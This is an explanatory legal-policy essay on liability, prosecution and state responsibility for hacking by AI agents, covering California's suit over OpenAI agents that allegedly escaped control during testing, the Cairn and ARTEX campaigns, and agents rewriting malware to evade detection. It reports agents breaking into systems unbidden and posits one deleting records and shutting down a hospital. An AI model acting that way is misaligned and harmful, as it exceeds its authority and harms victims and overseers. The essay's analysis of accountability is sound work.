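The most prominent government lawsuit over an AI agent's hacking involves no malicious operator. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face intrusion, in which OpenAI itself was the operator. Like Case C, the lawsuit concerns a company's responsibility for its own agents.

California Attorney General Bonta makes claims against OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable". He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly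 reported 27 such incidents, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). The total does not show how many incidents harmed anyone outside OpenAI.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the intrusion (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The first point is a weak defence, because a danger that every lab knows about is easier to foresee. The improvements may help OpenAI persuade a judge that a court order is unnecessary.

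Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be much larger if it counted a separate violation for every customer OpenAI had misled, but the court order may matter more to the company than the penalties.

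Public nuisance law usually deals with harms such as pollution, and courts disagree about how far to extend it. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes even though they knew it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply nuisance law to a drug company's marketing of opioids.

A win for California would not make AI companies liable for every criminal customer, but it could help those customers' victims. If a company should have foreseen that its agents would break into computers without being told to, it would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a criminal telling them to do so.

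### The dispute over a liability exemption

In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that he opposed giving AI labs the "liability exemption" he said they were asking for, according to ABC News. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, quotes him as telling the companies, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility".

Congress has limited other industries' liability for what people do with their products and services. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields online services from most claims over material their users post. A 2005 law protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, unless the makers knowingly broke certain laws. In 2025 the Supreme Court relied on that law to dismiss Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales to drug cartels.

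An AI company could argue that, like a gun maker, it sells a lawful product to customers whose crimes it cannot prevent, and that unlimited claims would discourage useful research. But unlike a gun maker, a company that hosts its model can monitor and stop it after selling access. A complete exemption from liability would remove a financial reason for the company to do this.

The Trump administration has also considered narrower protection. A White House task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Reducing a company's fine when it reports a failure is easier to justify than stopping the victims from suing, because regulators may learn about a danger they would otherwise have missed.

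Members of Congress have proposed increasing companies' liability. A Senate draft bill from September would create a duty of care for AI companies but override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Depending on its final wording, the bill could help victims in some states and take away rights in others, for example by overriding California's ban on the defence that an AI acted autonomously. In October, a House Democrat proposed a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Democrats are preparing more liability bills for January, when they take control of Congress, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

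### Objective standards and no-fault liability

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose judging AI by objective standards. Because an AI program has no intentions, they would ask whether it behaved as a reasonable person would in its position, and hold the people and companies behind it to that standard. Otherwise, a company could reduce its legal duties by replacing an employee with software. An objective standard would help the rival in Case C, where nobody intended a break-in. In Case A, the director's intention is real and needs no substitute, but the standard could still apply to the company that supplied the agent.

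An online essay, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, goes much further, proposing that anyone who deploys a model be liable for its actions as if they had performed them personally, even in criminal law. If an offence required intent, a court would ask whether the AI had intended the act. Google would be liable for another company's model running on its hardware, and a private individual would be liable for a model they ran at home.

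One reader of the essay accepted that a dog's owner should pay for a victim's stitches, but thought it "deranged" to treat the owner as having bitten the victim. Another predicted that individuals would set up shell companies to avoid prosecution. The proposal would also give odd results in Case A. A provider that had taken every reasonable precaution could be guilty of theft if the agent knew it was stealing, but not if the director had convinced the agent that the job was an authorised test, because the agent would then lack criminal intent. The harm would be the same either way.

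The best argument for no-fault liability is that it encourages companies to study their models' dangers. Under a negligence rule, a company that does this creates documents that a victim can use against it, so it may prefer not to look. If it has to pay for the harm regardless of fault, it has good reason to find the dangers and reduce them. Civil liability would be enough to achieve this.

American law imposes strict civil liability for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, wants to extend this rule to advanced AI because nobody can completely remove the risk it creates for digital infrastructure. The rule can apply even when a criminal causes the harm. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up a store of explosives to conceal their theft, and the Alaska Supreme Court held the companies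 that stored the explosives liable for damage to nearby property.

Courts are less likely to apply this rule to activities in common use, so a company could argue that everyday office agents fall outside it. An experimental hacking model with its safeguards off is much more like a store of explosives. Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source development, and might push AI companies into competing with their own customers.

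### Agents that refuse to break the law

Compensation comes after the harm, but AI agents could also be designed to refuse to commit the crime, as Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law for their users whenever they could get away with it. They are particularly worried about governments, because AI henchmen could replace the people whose cooperation an official now needs to abuse power, some of whom may refuse.

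This proposal is the most direct response to Case A, because an agent that recognised the order as a crime would refuse it. Courts could also test how often a developer's agents refused clearly illegal orders.

The main weakness of requiring AI agents to obey the law is that an agent has to know the facts as well as the law. Whether a login is a crime or a security test can depend on a contract the agent has never seen. Refusing every doubtful request would deprive honest testers of a useful tool, but criminals will lie if the agent trusts every claim of permission. The agent could ask for proof of permission before attacking a computer the operator does not own. Laws also differ between countries, and some are unjust, so legislators would have to decide which ones an agent must obey. A criminal could avoid these restrictions by retraining an open-weight model to stop refusing.

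### Reporting dangerous users

Courts are already considering a claim that an AI company should have warned the police about a chatbot user. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT conversations about gun violence in June 2025 but did not alert the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The province sued in September. It alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, as Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports. Victims and relatives have also sued, alleging negligence and aiding and abetting.

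OpenAI asked the courts on 7 December to dismiss the claims. It argued that it does not have the special duty to warn that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It also said that ChatGPT had refused the user's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The refusals suggest that some safeguards worked, but their number could also support the argument that the company had been warned.

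The comparison with psychotherapists comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A therapist knows the patient and has professional training, whereas an AI company may have only text from a stranger, who could be writing a novel. But the comparison is closer when trained staff have read the conversations and concluded that the threat is real.

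Legislators could settle the matter by creating a duty to report. American law already requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material they discover, though not to search for it. A broad duty to report suspicious conversations would be riskier. American banks send the government millions of reports about suspicious transactions each year, partly because they can be penalized for reporting too little. An AI company with the same incentive might send the police the private thoughts of many harmless people, and those who most needed help might stop asking for it.

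A duty limited to serious, specific threats that a human has reviewed would avoid much of this. It would especially suit AI agents, because an agent's log can show a crime in progress, not just talk of one. If the director's agent is copying files from the rival's server, the provider can stop the session and warn the rival. Anthropic warned affected organisations during the 2025 espionage campaign, so such warnings are at least sometimes practical.

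### Would the operator get off more lightly?

Making companies pay should encourage them to prevent crimes, but only if the precautions work. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant is negligent if the cost of a precaution (*B*) is less than the probability of harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). Suppose a provider could check its customers' identities for $300,000 a year, and that without the checks there is a 40% chance each year that a criminal customer will cause $2 million of damage. *P* × *L* is $800,000, which is more than the checks cost, so if they would prevent all of the damage, skipping them looks negligent.

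Now suppose the criminals would switch to open-weight models and still cause three-quarters of this expected harm. The checks would then prevent only $200,000 of harm a year, which is less than they cost. Liability is therefore most useful where a hosted model gives criminals an ability they cannot easily get elsewhere.

The other worry is that blaming the company will help the operator. The law can largely prevent this. A company's carelessness is no defence to the operator's crime. In *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020), California's Supreme Court also held that people who deliberately harm someone cannot reduce the damages they owe for pain and suffering by pointing to others' negligence. Jurors may be harder to control, though Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that a careless developer would distract them less when the operator had ordered the crime.

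Victims could also lose interest in finding the operator once a rich company had paid them. A court or legislature could counter this by letting the company recover the money from the operator. A provider that had to compensate the rival first would then have a financial reason to search its own logs for the director.

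## Are the people behind harmful agents caught and punished?

The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which attackers used AI or credible evidence suggests they did. It classes 25 as autonomous, meaning the AI ran the attack on its own, and 67 as semi-autonomous. In the other 197, AI only assisted a human, for example by cloning a voice for a fraudulent phone call. None of the 27 attacks from 2024 were autonomous or semi-autonomous, compared with 13 of the 80 from 2025 and 79 of the 177 from 2026.

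Miessler (2026) says he built the site *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* to find out how much attackers really use AI. Each entry has one of three grades. An attack is "confirmed" if the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attackers used AI and has evidence such as recovered prompts. It is "strong" if a credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as code that a language model seems to have written. It is "suspected" if AI use is plausible but the evidence is thin, second-hand or only the attacker's own claim. The site has 146 confirmed entries, 110 strong and 33 suspected. An attack can be confirmed even when nobody knows who ordered it, because the grades concern only whether the attackers used AI.

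The site counts published reports, which it says show "what got noticed and written up". It misses attacks that victims kept quiet about, and some of the rise since 2024 may reflect greater interest in the subject. Each operation is one entry, whether it hit a hundred companies or was a single failed phone call. Each of 201 entries has only one independent publisher, so nobody else has confirmed the report.

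Miessler says each entry gives the evidence grade, the model, what the AI did and the sources. That list does not include arrests or convictions, so readers cannot tell from the totals what share of the attackers the police have caught.

No court appears to have convicted anyone yet for directing an agent to hack. This is only weak evidence that these operators will escape punishment, because 79 of the 92 attacks in which AI did some of the attacking date from 2026, and such cases can take years. For example, the commodities trader Michael Coscia placed his decoy orders in 2011, and the appeal court did not rule until 2017.

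### What happened to the operators

*How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (Claims Journal, October 2026), a Reuters story, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agents broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. The hacker used Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre Fagerland, 2026) explains that the operator gives the program a starting point and a goal. The agents then work towards the goal by posting each discovery on a shared board and deciding what to try next. The operator can add hints along the way.

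The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. The agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites, and a successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of AI models, or $50 per successful break-in.

Fagerland found the campaign by scanning the internet for Cairn control panels that their owners had left open. He could read the operators' goals, which is better evidence of purpose than most investigators get, but not their names. He grouped the panels by their targets, language and instructions, and labelled the busiest group, with 14 panels, AIA0001. He calls it a group, whereas Reuters describes one hacker, so the number of people is uncertain. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports on Chinese-speaking attackers who used Cairn against at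 least 19 organisations. A shared language and a free program are not enough to show whether these were the same people.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes operators with very different purposes. According to *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026), affiliates of the crime group ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 cloud access tokens from over 40 corporate accounts in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Two undergraduates at a Chinese university had agents searching for software flaws around the clock. A lone hacktivist used stolen API keys to attack European political parties. In an espionage campaign linked to "JackPoterz", agents checked whether security products had detected the malware and, if so, rewrote it.

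Anthropic said it had disrupted all these operations and shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. Disrupting an operation can protect future victims, but an operator who loses one account can often continue with another company's model. Around the start of October 2026, somebody attacked at least five South Korean lenders. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the attacker ran the hacking tool ARTEX with models from three companies.

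| Case | What the operator wanted | What the agents did | Has anyone publicly identified the operator? | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean data thefts, 2025–26 | Personal data and extortion money | Helped to break into 60 companies | Police say they have | Police detained the alleged ringleader and sent the case to prosecutors |
| Attacks on South Korean lenders, 2026 | Probably money | Ran ARTEX with several models | No, but a security firm suspects a Chinese speaker | Police were still searching in October |
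| Cairn campaign, 2026 | Lasting access to online shops, probably for money | Did almost all the hacking | No | No arrest reported |
| Mexican government bodies, 2025–26 | Government data | Helped to break in and take data | No | The authorities denied the breach |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Access to companies' cloud accounts | Did nearly all the work | Not by Anthropic | Anthropic disrupted the operation |
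| "JackPoterz", 2026 | Espionage | Rewrote malware to avoid detection, among other tasks | Only by an online name | Anthropic disrupted the operation |
| Students in China, 2026 | Unknown software flaws | Searched for flaws around the clock | Only as undergraduates | Anthropic disrupted the operation |

The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) notes that the Mexican authorities denied the breach, although expert analysis indicated that it had happened. The denial is another obstacle in this case, because a government is unlikely to prosecute anyone for a crime it says didn't happen.

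### The arrest in Seoul

The South Korean data thefts are the clearest case in which police have caught someone they accuse of using agents to hack. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that seven suspects allegedly stole 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations and demanded a total of 360 million won from 38 of them. Police referred the alleged ringleader, a 32-year-old already in detention, to prosecutors on 23 October 2026 and were still questioning the others.

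*南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026) reports South Korea's first arrest of suspects in a large AI-assisted hacking operation. One suspect allegedly began by using ordinary scanning software to look for weaknesses in websites, then added an AI coding agent and ARTEX at the end of August 2026 and broke into 60 companies in the next 44 days.

If those figures are right, the ring broke into about 30 organisations in the year before he had these tools, or two or three a month, and about 40 a month afterwards. The agents may not account for the whole increase, because he could also have become more skilled or prepared some targets in advance.

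Police said that he had no formal training in information technology and had learned from YouTube videos and blogs. But he had worked at a security company from 2019 to 2022, carrying out mock attacks, so the case is weak evidence that a complete beginner could do the same. ARTEX can save an attacker time. *FBI Says ARTEX AI Tool Helped Hackers Gain Privileged Access* (Ahmed, 2026) reports the FBI's finding that it helped hackers get privileged access in under three hours.

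The charges are extortion, attempted extortion and hacking offences under South Korea's communications network law. If the allegations are true, this is a version of Case A. Extortion gives police more to trace than simple copying does, because the criminal has to contact the victims and arrange a payment.

In September 2026, Dutch police arrested a 24-year-old man from Amsterdam in their investigation of ShinyHunters, according to IBTimes UK's *Convicted Hacker Umbreon Arrested on Suspicion of Aiding ShinyHunters* (2026). Several groups of criminals are linked to ShinyHunters, so the arrest does not show that he took part in the breaches Anthropic described.

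### Chatbots that helped and agents that acted

Police have had more success against people who used AI to write or draw something and did the rest themselves. In October 2024, a Tokyo court gave a man a suspended three-year prison sentence for creating malware with the help of chatbots. In 2025, Japanese police arrested three teenagers over break-ins at the phone company Rakuten Mobile, and another over an attack on the internet café chain Kaikatsu Club. They suspected the teenagers of using ChatGPT to help write their programs. *AI Hacking Incidents* classes both cases as attacks in which AI assisted a human, and grades the evidence of AI use as only "suspected".

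In Britain and the EU, the best-known arrests involve sexual images of children. In 2024, a British court sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison for offences that included making such images with AI software. In February 2025, Europol announced 25 arrests in an operation against a group that shared such AI-generated images. *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*, a 2024 speech for the US Justice Department, gives two similar American examples, a soldier in Alaska and a man in Wisconsin.

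These cases show that criminals who use AI can be caught. They are a poor guide to how courts will treat agents, because the software did not choose a victim or decide how to break into anything. The same is true of the Sydney prosecution, in which a man allegedly had ChatGPT write a program to download court documents. The Seoul case may come closer to testing an operator's responsibility for what agents did, although the defence could also argue about something else, such as who was using the computer.

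### Why investigations stall

If police in Tokyo wanted to identify the Cairn hacker, some of whose victims are Japanese, they might need customer records from the company that hosted the control panels, account records from Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek in China, and server logs from victims in several countries. Japanese police cannot usually order a foreign company to hand over its records, so they normally ask the foreign government for help under a mutual legal assistance treaty. Officials there check the request and may need a court order before the company has to produce anything.

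A review group appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer other countries' requests for records. The Cairn agents typically needed 23 hours to break into a website. A preservation request can keep the records from being deleted while the police wait, but if the records lead to a stolen account or a rented server in another country, the police have to start again with that country's government.

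Some governments have agreed on faster ways to obtain evidence from abroad. Since 2022, British and American authorities investigating serious crimes have been able to send certain orders directly to companies in the other country. EU rules due to apply from August 2026 give service providers ten days to produce evidence for authorities in another member state, or eight hours in an emergency. Neither arrangement would require a Chinese company to answer a request from Japan.

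Police may be unable to arrest a suspect even when they know who it is. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens, and Chinese law has a similar ban. These bans protect suspects mainly while they stay in their own country. Swiss police arrested the Russian businessman Vladislav Klyushin in 2021 when he arrived for a skiing holiday, and Switzerland extradited him to the United States. A court there sentenced him in 2023 to nine years in prison for trading on company information that hackers had stolen. He returned to Russia in a prisoner exchange in August 2024.

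Argentieri hoped that the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime would make it "much harder for Russia, China, and Iran to shield cybercriminals". The General Assembly adopted the treaty in December 2024, but it takes effect only after 40 states have ratified it. It would help police exchange electronic evidence and give members a legal basis for extradition. A member that refuses to extradite a suspect because the suspect is one of its citizens would have to refer the case to its own prosecutors. This rule could work well against ordinary thieves, but governments have little reason to prosecute hackers who work for them.

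When police cannot arrest anyone, they can still attack the criminals' equipment. Argentieri says American, British and other authorities seized the systems of LockBit, a ransomware group that locked victims' files and demanded payment. The FBI also gave victims of another ransomware group, AlphV/Blackcat, a tool that unlocked their files and saved them from about $68 million in demands. Someone running a campaign with AI agents needs servers, accounts and usually somebody else's model. Authorities can cut off each of these, but an operator who has copies of everything may be working again within days.

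Better tracing could also change how criminals use agents. Every message from an operator to an agent may leave evidence of who sent it. A careful operator might therefore send one short instruction and leave the agent alone, accepting that it will make some mistakes. Investigators would then have fewer chances to identify the operator, and victims would face a greater risk of harm that nobody ordered.

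### When the attacker works for a state

Anthropic attributed the 2025 espionage campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Otto writes that JackPoterz behaved like Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments consider part of Russian intelligence. A state is unlikely to hand over its own hackers, but it may itself be responsible under international law.

The main rules are in a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as a statement of existing law. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs, including its army and intelligence services, counts as an act of the state. Article 8 extends this to people outside the government if they acted on the state's instructions or "under the direction or control of" the state.

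The International Court of Justice interprets "control" strictly. In *Nicaragua v United States* (1986), the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but the court did not hold it responsible for their abuses because the evidence did not show that it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test of "overall control" in *Tadić* (1999), but the International Court of Justice kept its own test in a 2007 case about genocide in Bosnia. A government that pays a private hacking firm and supplies it with AI models is therefore not automatically responsible for every break-in, but it would be responsible for a particular break-in that one of its officials had ordered.

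An AI agent is not a "person" under Article 8. The simplest solution is to treat the agent as a tool, as in criminal law. If an intelligence officer runs the agent, the state is responsible under Article 4, and if a contractor runs it on the officer's instructions, Article 8 applies.

State responsibility is harder to decide when the agent does more than the officer asked for. Suppose an officer tells a contractor to copy a foreign ministry's emails, and the contractor's agent also deletes the ministry's access records and shuts down a hospital. Under the Commission's commentary, the answer depends on whether the unauthorised conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Deleting the records to hide the theft looks incidental, but shutting down the hospital seems to go beyond the mission, so the state would be responsible for the shutdown only if it also had effective control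 of that part of the operation.

The victim's government would also have to show that the state had broken an international obligation. Shutting down a hospital would probably break one. Spying might not, because international law does not clearly forbid it, although most countries make it a crime. Proving that the state was involved is also difficult. If JackPoterz chose the same kinds of targets as Russian intelligence, that is a good reason to investigate a connection, but it does not prove that a Russian official gave any instructions.

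A state may still have duties even if it gives no instructions. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. Governments disagree about how far this obliges them to stop hackers.

A responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct and repair the harm. If it does not, the injured state can take proportionate countermeasures. The International Court of Justice can hear the dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. These remedies do not imprison the operator, but under Article 58 a state's responsibility does not remove that of the individuals who acted for it, so the victim's country can still charge the contractor with hacking if it gets the chance.

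### Would heavier sentences deter operators?

In February 2024, the US Deputy Attorney General, Lisa Monaco, announced that federal prosecutors would seek longer sentences when the misuse of AI made a crime significantly more dangerous. She compared AI to guns, which have long led to harsher penalties when used in crimes. Argentieri repeated the policy later that year. The Justice Department has since archived her speech with a warning that the information may be outdated, but this does not show that it has dropped the policy. The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 makes AI-enabled break-ins a priority for prosecutors, which is different from asking for longer sentences.

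Monaco's comparison suits an autonomous agent fairly well. A robber who carries a gun creates a risk of death even if nobody fires it, and an operator who sends an agent into a hospital's network creates a risk of damage that nobody ordered. The comparison is much less convincing for a fraudster who uses a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email. If most criminals use AI in some way, penalizing any use of it would no longer single out the most dangerous ones.

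American judges could already take much of the additional harm into account. The federal sentencing guidelines in force when Monaco spoke recommended longer sentences for larger losses and more victims. A judge who added more time because AI had made the larger scale possible might be punishing the same harm twice. The guidelines also recommended an increase for "sophisticated means" if the defendant had intentionally used them or caused their use. An amateur whose agent discovered a subtle flaw could argue that they had asked it to break in but knew nothing about its method.

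Longer sentences will deter few people who do not expect to be caught. An operator with a 2% chance of a five-year sentence faces an expected punishment of about 37 days in prison. Doubling either the sentence or the chance of conviction would raise that to 73 days, but criminologists such as Daniel Nagin have found that the likelihood of punishment deters crime much more effectively than its length. If an operator's government will not extradite them, the chance of conviction may be close to zero, and doubling the sentence would make almost no difference.

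A special penalty for AI would give operators another reason to destroy their logs, which investigators need to find accomplices and stolen data. Reducing sentences for operators who shut down their agents and hand over the logs might help victims more.

Someone can deserve a longer sentence even if it deters nobody. A person who sends agents against 1,200 companies has tried to do far more harm than the sales director who targeted a single rival. A judge can account for this in the sentence by considering how many companies the person attacked and what the attacker hoped to take, without adding time for the use of AI.
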